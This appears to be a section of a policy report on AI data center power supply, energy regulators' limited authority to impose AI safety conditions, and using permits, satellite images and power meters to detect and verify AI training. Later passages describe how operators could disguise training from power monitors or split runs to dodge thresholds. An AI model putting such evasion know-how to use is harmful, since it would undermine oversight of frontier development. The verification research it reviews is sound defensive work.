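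OpenAI's plans also depend on financing. Epoch AI expects Stargate's scale to make it difficult to finance and equip, and notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Epoch AI's data center list now names Microsoft as the owner and user of an expansion there. When one company withdraws, another may therefore get the computers, without much reducing the industry's total.

Local opposition stops many projects, but mostly at an early stage. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that nearly all such projects were still only plans and would not have added capacity in 2026 anyway. They make an exception for projects like the one in New Mexico, where opponents added months to permits and hearings.

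### Epoch AI's case that power adds only months

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would probably add months, not years, to construction times. It thinks American power supply has been flat in recent decades because the country did not need more, not because it can no longer build, as many people believe. Electricity prices have barely risen faster than inflation in 20 years, and they should have climbed if customers had wanted much more power than utilities could supply.

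Epoch AI assumes that American AI will need 100 GW by 2030, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. Total electricity demand would have to grow by 2–3% a year, which last happened in the 1980s. Gas, solar and flexible demand could each provide tens of gigawatts, and Epoch AI thinks they would probably be enough together.

Developers should also be able to afford the power, because chips cost about ten times as much. If a company spends $10 billion on chips and $1 billion on power, tripling the price of power raises its total bill by 18%, to $13 billion. A company that has already committed the money for chips is unlikely to leave them idle to avoid that increase. Epoch AI also suspects that companies complain about power partly because they want it to be cheaper.

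The cost argument explains why one AI company can outbid a factory or a small developer for a turbine. It is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because if every AI company doubles its offer for the same turbines, the price rises but supply stays fixed until manufacturers expand. Spending more also doesn't always secure permission to build. Oracle was willing to switch to fuel cells in New Mexico, but it still needed a route for the pipeline.

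The case is also weak on timing, because adding up what gas, solar and flexible demand could provide by 2030 does not show that enough will be ready in 2027. The case for gas has weakened since Epoch AI wrote. GE Vernova's turbine backlog ran into 2028 then, and by mid-2026 its deliveries stretched to 2031. Wang of Sightline doubts that on-site power can replace the grid at scale. In her firm's data, only 3% of the data centers due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on on-site power, although several of the biggest projects planned to combine it with a grid connection.

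In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China would win the AI race because it adds power capacity faster. Epoch AI agrees that China builds faster but says the country doesn't have enough good chips to use the advantage.

For the leading companies, the evidence so far supports Epoch AI's estimate more than the more pessimistic view. The largest sites kept growing at the expected rate through mid-2026, and the pause expected in 2027 would put them only a few months behind. A single campus can still be delayed by years, but OpenAI has seven Stargate sites in the United States, so such a delay at one would affect only part of its expansion.

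### What a late campus costs in time

Suppose a developer has 1 GW of capacity and plans to double it within a year, but 40% of the new capacity is late. The developer ends the year with 1.6 GW instead of 2 GW.

A developer that doubles its capacity every year reaches 1.6 GW in 0.68 years, or a little over eight months. This one took twelve months, so it is just under four months behind. The 40% late share is the middle of Sightline's range and probably too pessimistic for a leading AI company. If 26% of the addition were late, matching the share of projects that missed their dates in 2025, the developer would be about two and a half months behind.

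The lag grows if delays repeat. A developer whose capacity grows only 1.6-fold each year has 4.1 GW after three years instead of 8 GW, and is almost a year behind. If the late 0.4 GW opens a few months into the second year and the next expansion is on time, the developer catches up. The disagreement over "months, not years" therefore depends on whether delays repeat. A turbine shortage lasting until 2031 could cause repeated delays, while a dispute over one pipeline normally would not.

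A developer can also rent capacity while it waits. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI. Renting adds no computing capacity to the industry as a whole, but it shifts existing capacity to customers that need it more than the owner does.

### From late computers to late capabilities

Because algorithms also improve, a developer with 20% less computing than planned does not necessarily have models that are 20% worse or four months late. A 2024 study cited in EPRI's paper found that, over about a decade, the computing needed to get the same result from a language model fell by two-thirds each year. Researchers combine this gain with the growth in hardware in a measure called effective compute.

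In the example, the developer planned to double its power. If its chips also become 1.4 times as efficient and its algorithms three times as efficient, its effective computing should grow 8.4-fold in a year (2 × 1.4 × 3). At that rate, a 20% power shortfall sets the developer back about five and a half weeks, rather than the four months it would if only power were growing.

This calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. The shortage may slow that improvement, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also need computers. If the shortage reduced the annual gain from threefold to 2.5-fold, effective computing would end the year a third below the plan, and the developer would be about ten weeks behind. The threefold figure is a rough average from the past, and recent progress may be faster or slower.

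The developer can also shift computing capacity from serving users to training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies divide their power about equally between these three uses. With 2 GW, the developer in the example would have had about 0.67 GW for each. With 1.6 GW, it can give training and experiments all the power it planned and have 0.27 GW left for users, which is 60% less than planned and 20% less than it uses for them now.

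Few companies would want to do this for long. They would have to slow their services, raise prices or turn customers away, and the lost revenue would make the next campus harder to finance. A developer could instead protect its most important training run and cut back on experiments. A model's final training run appears to take only a minor share of research computing, so most companies could probably keep it on schedule through a short delay in getting power. Later progress would suffer, however, because researchers would have tested fewer ideas.

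### Why Anthropic's six-week delay is different

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the delay will last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the six weeks.

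Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial," because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible, because a delay that long can put Anthropic behind its competitors while hardly changing when some company first builds a dangerous model.

Applying the same 5–7% to the four-month lag in the example would give a delay of about a week, but a power shortage is not comparable to Anthropic's delay. Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining and not to the rest of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), so the company can use its chips for experiments or customers in the meantime. A developer whose new campus has no electricity cannot use the chips there for anything.

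The other reason is that Anthropic's competitors did not have to stop. Similarly, when one company's campus is delayed, other developers can carry on and may even rent capacity to the delayed company. But a shortage of turbines or a slow grid operator can hold up several leading companies at once. None of them could then easily make up for the others' lost time, and this would probably delay the next advance by weeks or months instead of days.

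## Oversight lever: can a power approval carry conditions about AI?

No American energy regulator has clear authority to make a company test its AI models before it gets electricity. Regulators can consider AI only if the law lets them, and legislators wrote most energy laws to deal with radiation, pollution, reliability and prices. A shortage of power can delay a frontier model, but it doesn't give anyone a say over what the company builds. A government can set conditions much more freely when it owns the land, and the Biden administration tried to do this.

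### The NRC: radiation and nuclear security

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC may license a reactor only if it would not endanger public health and safety or "the common defense and security." Courts have read the last phrase narrowly, which may limit its use for AI oversight even though a powerful model could threaten national security. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), an opponent of Florida's Turkey Point plant argued that the plant needed protection against an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court let the commission, the NRC's predecessor, leave that risk out of its review. The judges thought Congress had mainly wanted to keep nuclear material and secrets out of hostile hands.

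The safety mandate is narrow too. In 1969, another appeals court held that the commission could not consider the warm water that the Vermont Yankee plant would release into the Connecticut River, because its authority covered only radiation. Congress soon required agencies to study such environmental effects, but it did not make the commission a general regulator. Since the safety mandate did not cover the plant's own warm water, it is very unlikely to cover how a customer uses the electricity.

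The NRC would still consider a data center next door as a physical hazard, but it would have no reason to ask what the computers were calculating. It could ask whether a fire in the campus's diesel tanks might reach the reactor, or how the plant would cope if 500 MW of demand vanished at once.

A nuclear license could carry conditions about AI, but only if Congress authorized them. Congress has authorized conditions unrelated to radiation before. From 1970 to 2005, the law required an antitrust review of new commercial reactors, with advice from the Justice Department. Regulators used those reviews to make some utilities share power or transmission lines with smaller competitors.

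### What an environmental review has to cover

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It generally doesn't apply to a campus on private land that needs no federal permit or money. Even where it applies, two Supreme Court decisions make it a poor tool for examining AI.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had to decide whether the undamaged reactor, now called Crane, could restart. A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), wanted the agency to study the psychological harm to neighbors who feared another accident. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Metropolitan Edison v. PANE* (1983). The justices accepted that fear could damage people's health, but they held that NEPA covers an effect only if it has "a reasonably close causal relationship"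 to a change in the physical environment, and that the risk of an accident is not such a change.

If opponents of Crane's current restart asked the NRC to study whether Microsoft's customers might train a dangerous model, their claim would be weaker than PANE's, which at least concerned people living beside the plant. The reactor would supply the grid, the grid would supply a data center, a company would decide to train the model, and somebody would have to misuse it or lose control of it. The harm would come from software and from several people's separate decisions.

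*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) weakens it further. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and a lower court faulted the board for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the lower court without dissent. It held that agencies do not have to study the effects of separate projects and that judges should usually defer to an agency's decision about how far its study should extend. The NRC could therefore study a reactor and leave out a data center on the other side of the state. If the two shared a site, the NRC might include the data center's land and water use, but it would not have to examine the AI models.

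Even if opponents won such a case, they would get only a study. NEPA governs what an agency must investigate before it decides, but it doesn't give the agency power to make model testing a license condition.

### FERC and equal treatment

The Federal Power Act bars utilities from "undue" discrimination between customers, so a utility can treat two customers differently if they differ in a way that matters to the service. Suppose a 500 MW training cluster can drop 300 MW of demand within seconds, while a 500 MW aluminum smelter runs steadily. A grid operator could reasonably require the cluster's owner to install batteries that smooth its demand.

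Suppose two identical 500 MW clusters apply, and only one of the developers has let outsiders test its models. Both clusters put the same strain on the grid, so FERC would struggle to justify serving one sooner. PJM's plan to cut off data centers that lacked matching generation already appeared discriminatory to FERC, even though it addressed a shortage of electricity.

The Supreme Court has also refused to let the commission use its authority to pursue social goals in general. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups argued that FERC's predecessor should ban job discrimination by the companies it regulated because the law told it to serve the "public interest." The Court held that the phrase takes its meaning from the law's purpose, which was mainly to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could, however, stop companies from passing the costs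 of illegal discrimination on to customers.

By the same logic, FERC can deal with AI where it affects the price or reliability of electricity. Its best argument for doing so is probably its power to approve reliability standards for users of the high-voltage grid. Someone who hacked the controls of a 1 GW campus could switch its demand on and off and destabilize the regional grid, so FERC might support a rule on protecting those controls. It could not easily extend that rule to cover whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

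### States and utilities

A utility's service terms can require deposits and emergency cuts, and they can also single out data centers. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years. The commission could defend the different treatment because other customers would pay for unused lines if a data center never opened. State laws also generally prohibit unreasonable discrimination, and a condition about model safety has no similar link to the cost of service.

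Many states also require a siting certificate for a large power plant or transmission line. The officials who issue it consider need, cost and environmental harm, and often a broader "public interest." They can require a campus's gas plant to be quieter or cleaner. If they required tests of the AI models it would power, the developer could argue, as in the NAACP case, that these criteria do not cover such tests. The certificate usually covers the plant, not its customer, so a campus that buys power from the grid may not need one.

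State legislatures have more freedom than their commissions and could make a safety plan a condition of getting power. A legislature would be wise to attach the condition to retail service, because FERC claims exclusive authority over transmission studies. A developer might still sue, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

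TVA is unusual because the federal government owns it. Its policy requires a board vote on any new customer above 100 MW, and in November 2024 the board approved 150 MW for xAI in Memphis. This was close to a federal vote on whether a frontier developer could have grid power, but the debate was about the grid and the local community. As a seller, the government can negotiate terms that it could not impose as a regulator, and as a landlord it has even more freedom to do so.

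### What Biden asked of developers on federal land

On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find sites they could lease for frontier AI data centers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is the clearest American attempt to attach conditions about AI to sites where companies could get land and power. It also required developers to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour.

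Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned and how they would secure the site. The leases would require developers to protect their model weights, the numbers someone could steal to copy a model, under federal security standards. Developers would also have to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing office, on "collaborative research and evaluations" of their models. They would work with the government on recurring assessments of the models' implications for national security.

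The evaluation terms were broad for a lease, but their coverage still depended on where a company chose to work. They applied to any model that the company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, or in the course of work there. If a company trained model A on federal land and model B in Texas, the government could expect to test A, but it could expect to test B only if the company later brought it to the federal site or used it in work there.

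Biden's terms gave the government more access to AI models than control over them. The order did not require a model to pass any test or let the AI Safety Institute stop a training run or a release. The penalties it called for were in a separate set of rules on protecting computing hardware. The departments also had to include the lease terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities," so a developer could have disputed some of them.

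Nobody learned whether developers would have accepted the terms. The departments were supposed to invite proposals by the end of March 2025 and pick winners by the end of June. In April, the Department of Energy was still asking companies for information about 16 possible sites, in a document that was not a formal solicitation. Trump revoked the order on July 23, so the terms probably never reached a signed lease.

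### What replaced the order

Trump's order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still offers federal land but contains no terms on model evaluation or the security of model weights. It covers data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand for AI, and it directs agencies to offer financial support and speed up environmental reviews. If a federal loan or grant pays for less than half of a project, agencies are to presume that they have too little control over it to require a NEPA review.

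In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." That explains why Trump dropped the clean power rules, but it doesn't explain well why he also dropped the security terms, which had little to do with DEI or climate.

The Energy Department has since written some security terms of its own. The most detailed public example is its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which invited developers to lease about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

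| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Oak Ridge request, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the site | Applicants describe their planned frontier training | Applicants describe who will use the data center and how |
| Security | Federal standards that cover model weights | A security plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks |
| Model evaluation | An agreement with the AI Safety Institute, and recurring assessments | None in the general lease requirements |
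| Investors | Developers report them and limit the role of anyone the government considers a security risk | Majority American ownership, and updates on foreign ties within 15 business days |
| Enforcement | Penalties under separate hardware-security rules | The department can demand changes or end the lease |

As landlord at Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy would have powers that few regulators have. Its staff could enter the property at reasonable times, and the tenant could not sublet without its approval. The department would monitor security for the life of the lease and could terminate the lease over a serious risk that the tenant failed to fix. A clause on model testing would fit easily into such a lease. But in judging applicants, the department gave the most weight to their finances and what they would pay the government. The project plan, which includes security, was among the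 least important factors.

The Oak Ridge terms may never apply to anyone. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department turned down all the proposals for now, in August 2026, so it could finish and sign leases at two other former uranium plants.

The larger of those two sites is Portsmouth, in Ohio. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes a plan by SB Energy, a SoftBank company, for a 10 GW data center campus and 10 GW of new generation. SB Energy is to spend $4.2 billion on transmission and make spare capacity available to the grid. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power there for 20 years, more than six times what Colossus 2 has now. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and plans to use the campus for both frontier training and its products.

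OpenAI also promised to report each year on hiring, community investment, water and energy, but not on the models it trains at Portsmouth. It did not promise to let the government test those models as a condition of using the site.

The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah, Kentucky, where the power company NextEra would build 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. When the Department of Energy announced the project in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the state utility commission still had to approve the power contract. The department had said it would judge proposals for the site on technological readiness, finances and permitting plans, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah*.

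A third campus, of 1 GW, could follow at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) makes any lease there subject to safety and security evaluations. In context, these probably concern the site, and the announcement does not list the AI models as part of them.

The three campuses would total 12.8 GW, well over half of US AI capacity at the end of 2025. The leases could contain unannounced terms, and the department could still add terms to any lease it has not signed. Once a lease is signed, the department would need the tenant's consent or a clause that lets it change the rules, so if it wants to test the models, the best time to ask is before the 20-year commitment begins.

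### The case for using energy approvals

A company needs electricity before it can train a model, so a condition on the power supply can take effect before a dangerous model exists. A rule that applies only at release comes too late if thieves have already copied the weights, or if the company has been using the model internally for months.

Large sites are also hard to hide. A gigawatt campus needs a substation, cooling equipment and many construction workers, and only a few companies can afford one. It would be much easier for an inspector to track a few dozen campuses than every group of programmers with access to rented chips.

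Developers might accept conditions in return for speed. At the Carnegie Endowment's rate, each day of delay costs a 1 GW campus about $14 million. Connecting the campus 30 days earlier in exchange for model testing would be worth about $400 million to the developer, and the tests would probably cost far less. But the government can make this trade only if it can offer something that saves time, such as a lease on a site with spare transmission capacity, and an office that only adds a step to the process cannot.

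### The case against

NRC staff understand how reactors fail and utility planners understand how grids do, but neither group can judge whether an AI model would deceive its users or help someone carry out a cyberattack. If they had to approve models, they would either approve them without proper review or delay projects while they looked for experts. An official who disliked a project for other reasons could also use a vague safety condition to block it.

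Timing is a harder problem because a utility connects a campus once, while the tenant may train new models there for decades. If OpenAI trained a new frontier model at Portsmouth every six months, it would train 40 during its lease. None of them exists yet, so a safety review in 2028 could examine only the company's plans.

Many campuses also host several kinds of work for several tenants, and the owner may not develop models. At Portsmouth, SB Energy will own the data center and OpenAI will rent it, so a condition that binds only the utility's customer might not apply to the company training the models.

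Developers could also avoid the condition by building their own gas plants, splitting a training run among smaller sites, or training abroad. A condition that applied only to grid connections would give them another reason to build the gas plants, which would add pollution without making the models safer. The condition would therefore have to cover a site however it gets its power, which would make it look more like a data center license than a power approval.

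### What a workable law would need

A law could start with Trump's figure of 100 MW of AI demand as its threshold. An H100 chip uses 700 watts, or about 1.7 kilowatts including its share of the site's other consumption, so 100 MW supports roughly 59,000 chips. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about 50 days. A recent frontier run was about that size, so the threshold is sensible for now.

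A fixed 100 MW threshold would soon be outdated. If chips keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, in five years a site could do the same training run in the same time with about 19 MW. The law should therefore use megawatts only to decide which sites must register, and let an expert agency lower the threshold. The testing duty should depend on the total computing used to train each model across all sites, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by splitting the training between two 90 MW sites.

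The owner of a registered site would report which companies rent large amounts of computing there. A developer would notify the government before starting a training run above 10^26 calculations, protect the model's weights to a federal standard, and allow tests at agreed points during training and before release. The developer's duties would apply to every model above that threshold, not only to those covered by a single power approval.

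The utility should check only that the owner has a valid site certificate. In many places, utilities already connect a new home once a local inspector has approved the wiring. For AI, the inspector could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute), if Congress gave it the legal powers and staff. A one-week deadline for the site certificate would prevent a long delay, since the detailed work would come later, with each model.

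Fines, if large enough, are a more practical penalty for violating the conditions than cutting off the power. Disconnection would also shut down other tenants, and the sudden loss of 1 GW of demand could disturb the grid. The Clean Air Act's maximum daily fine for a violation is less than 1% of what a day's delay costs a 1 GW campus, so a developer in a hurry might pay it. A fine of $10 million a day would be harder to ignore. If the developer still refused to comply, a court could order it to stop the training run, with disconnection as a last resort at a site that serves only that developer.

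Under such a law, the owner of the hypothetical 1 GW campus would register during construction and receive its certificate within a week. Eight months after the campus opened, a tenant might give notice of a run of 3 × 10^26 calculations. The inspector would test the model partway through and again before release. If the tenant refused access, fines would begin, but everyone else would still have power.

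### Reviewing the models directly

By this point the law depends little on electricity. It sets a threshold for models, places a duty on developers and provides an inspector who understands AI, and Congress could enact all three without involving a utility.

Some governments already regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A two-hour delay would cost a 1 GW campus more than the maximum penalty for a violation. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 calculations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross it, evaluate the model, and protect it against theft. The Commission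 can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

The European rules show that direct regulation can begin before a model is finished, which removes part of the argument for acting through the power supply. They also apply to a model trained anywhere if the developer offers it in the EU. An American condition on electricity would not cover a model trained in Norway and sold in the United States.

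A direct law depends on developers to report their own training runs. A register of large sites and their tenants would let an inspector check those reports, and utilities could supply some of the information without having to judge any model.

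## What power use and permit files reveal about AI development

An official with no authority over an AI model may still have a detailed file on the building where a company trains it. Air agencies, utilities and counties collect facts about a site to decide on its generators, power lines and land use. Governments and researchers can use those facts to find large data centers and estimate their computing capacity, even if the approvals carry no conditions.

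### What each record contains

Anyone can look up the power plants in an interconnection queue, but utilities generally treat a data center's application, which gives its site, maximum demand and schedule, as confidential. Details tend to emerge when a utility builds something or answers residents' questions. In July 2024, the Memphis utility marked an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one for xAI's first data center on a satellite photograph. Later images showed a third substation, about as large as the second. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* estimates from its size that it could supply about 150 MW, which matches the utility's plans.

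Air permits are easier to find, because almost every large site needs one and many local governments post them online. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a permit gives the number and capacity of the generators, and the application often includes blueprints, the address and the owner's name. A permit for 100 generators of 3 MW each suggests a campus of about 300 MW. This inference is becoming less reliable, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than they need to run at full power.

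Both kinds of file describe plans, and many plans shrink or fail. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 campuses above 100 MW that developers have announced since 2021. It forecasts that half will be built and half of those will reach their planned capacity, so 25% of the planned power will be in use. That may be a little low, because a campus that falls short of its plan still uses some power. If the built campuses that fall short averaged half their planned capacity, the share would be 37.5%.

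Satellite images show what a developer has actually built. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures for a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures," but anyone who relied on the announcement would have thought the project was months further along than it was.

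### How Epoch AI estimates a site's power

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, then looks for them in satellite images. Cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show this equipment, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Analysts can count the fans in paid images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

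Since the electricity ends up as heat, the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type and dimensions, using specifications for hundreds of products, and then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak overhead for the whole site

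The first formula includes a cooling overhead because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. In the second formula, Epoch AI usually multiplies by 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

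Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so if it estimates 1,000 MW, there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 710 and 1,400 MW. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the cooling model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had used those same figures to adjust the model, so the comparison is not an independent test.

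Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### When later evidence tested the estimates

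Colossus 2 in Memphis provides the best test. By late August 2025, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 chillers there and estimated in *xAI's Colossus 2* that they could cool about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed the true figures in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The filing gives about 110,000 GB200s and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

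Epoch AI thinks the 210 MW covers only the servers, and adds networking and other equipment to reach 239 MW of IT power. Unless xAI added cooling before it switched the cluster on, the estimate from the chiller count was therefore about a sixth too low, which is still well within the stated margin.

In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 MW of cooling. The S-1 supports the images, since the first two clusters it describes total 430 MW and Epoch AI dates the second to April.

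Forecasts have been less accurate than estimates of what already exists. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 imply that only New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had done so. Colossus 2 passed that level between April and June, not in February as predicted. Microsoft's site near Atlanta was at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 GW, and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio was further behind.

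The other limit is coverage. Epoch AI's database grew from 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing in November 2025 to 96 sites with about 46% (uncertainty range 30% to 79%) in December 2026. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, which attract less attention, and in countries that publish fewer permits. Epoch AI can still study some large sites abroad. For example, it estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

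### From megawatts to a training run

A site drawing 20 MW, the threshold in a proposed moratorium on new data centers, can run about 11,400 H100s (20,000,000 ÷ 1,750). Each H100 needs about 1,750 watts (2.5 × 700), including its share of cooling and other equipment. If each completes 400 trillion useful operations per second, the site completes about 4.6 × 10^18 per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 22 million seconds, or a little over eight months.

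Nvidia's GB300, which xAI installed at Colossus 2 in 2026, uses more power than the H100 but has much more computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that adding 110,000 GB300s raised the site's IT power by about 251 MW and its computing capacity by the equivalent of 278,000 H100s. Each GB300 is therefore equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. It uses about 3.2 kW, including its share of cooling and electrical losses.

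| Chips at a 20 MW site | Number | Useful operations per second, each | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 11,400 | 400 trillion | just over 8 months |
| GB300 | 6,300 | about 1,000 trillion | 6 months |

Both times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which can roughly double the speed, so the GB300 site might finish in about three months. The site's power use would give little sign of which format it was using.

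An inspector who knows a site's power but not its chips can therefore misjudge its computing capacity. The ratio already varies among large sites:

| Site | IT power | Computing, in H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon's own chips) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
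| Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Stargate New Mexico, planned for late 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5,104,000 | 2,920 |

These are estimates too, and Epoch AI often infers the chip type from the owner and the opening date. If the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* is right, 20 MW of that hardware could finish the same training run in about ten weeks.

### Power monitoring in proposed AI agreements

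Several researchers want governments to use this kind of evidence to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals. Five would monitor power consumption to find hidden data centers. Four would use sensors outside the chips, which can include power meters, to check what a known data center is doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect hidden data centers only down to about 10 MW. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings, and inspectors would have many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

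For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory and confirm that they stay at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart also warn that many modest sites can work on one training run, which weakens any threshold based on the size of individual sites.

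Once inspectors know about a site, they need to find out what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power consumption would reveal this if a well-resourced government wanted to hide it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues were a little more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which lists power draw among the measurements that may distinguish developing a model from serving it to users. Research published in 2026 gives their view some support.

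### Training or service to users

Chips that train a model together exchange results about once a second. They use less power during each exchange, so the site's demand rises and falls at regular intervals. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this pattern, because the requests arrive at irregular times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the regular rhythm of training in power readings from a single meter for the whole site. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator that tried to disguise its training would usually still be caught within a day, and the most effective disguise would waste a lot of computing.

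A 1% false alarm rate is too high for constant use, because with 288 five-minute periods in a day, each site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a full day of readings with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, an inspector watching all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would get a false alarm about every ten days, which a small team could investigate.

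The method's main weakness is that nobody has yet tried it on a real data center. In the simulation, one job uses 90% of the computing power, while a real campus may divide its chips among several tenants. The simulation also assumes that the beat reaches the meter unchanged, although real sites have transformers, power supplies and often batteries between the chips and the meter. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also set off the alarm.

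Experiments on real chips have produced clearer results but require much closer access. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it running 17 AI models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished between training, serving a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

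*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on each of 110,000 chips would raise about 12,500 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to check a small sample or combine the readings. The method can also fail without warning if the operator runs training while the software is learning what normal work looks like.

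Utilities could not do any of this with their existing records. A typical billing meter records consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, while Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings per second. Billing data can show that a large site exists and roughly how hard it is running. To find out whether the site is training a model, a government would need its own meter and the legal right to install it.

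Even perfect measurements of power use would not show what kind of model a developer had trained. Two training runs of the same size can use the same amount of power when one produces a coding assistant and the other a system that can design a pathogen. An inspector could estimate the total computing from the power and the duration, but would need the developer's records, its staff or tests of the model to find out which model was trained.

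### What companies keep out of the files

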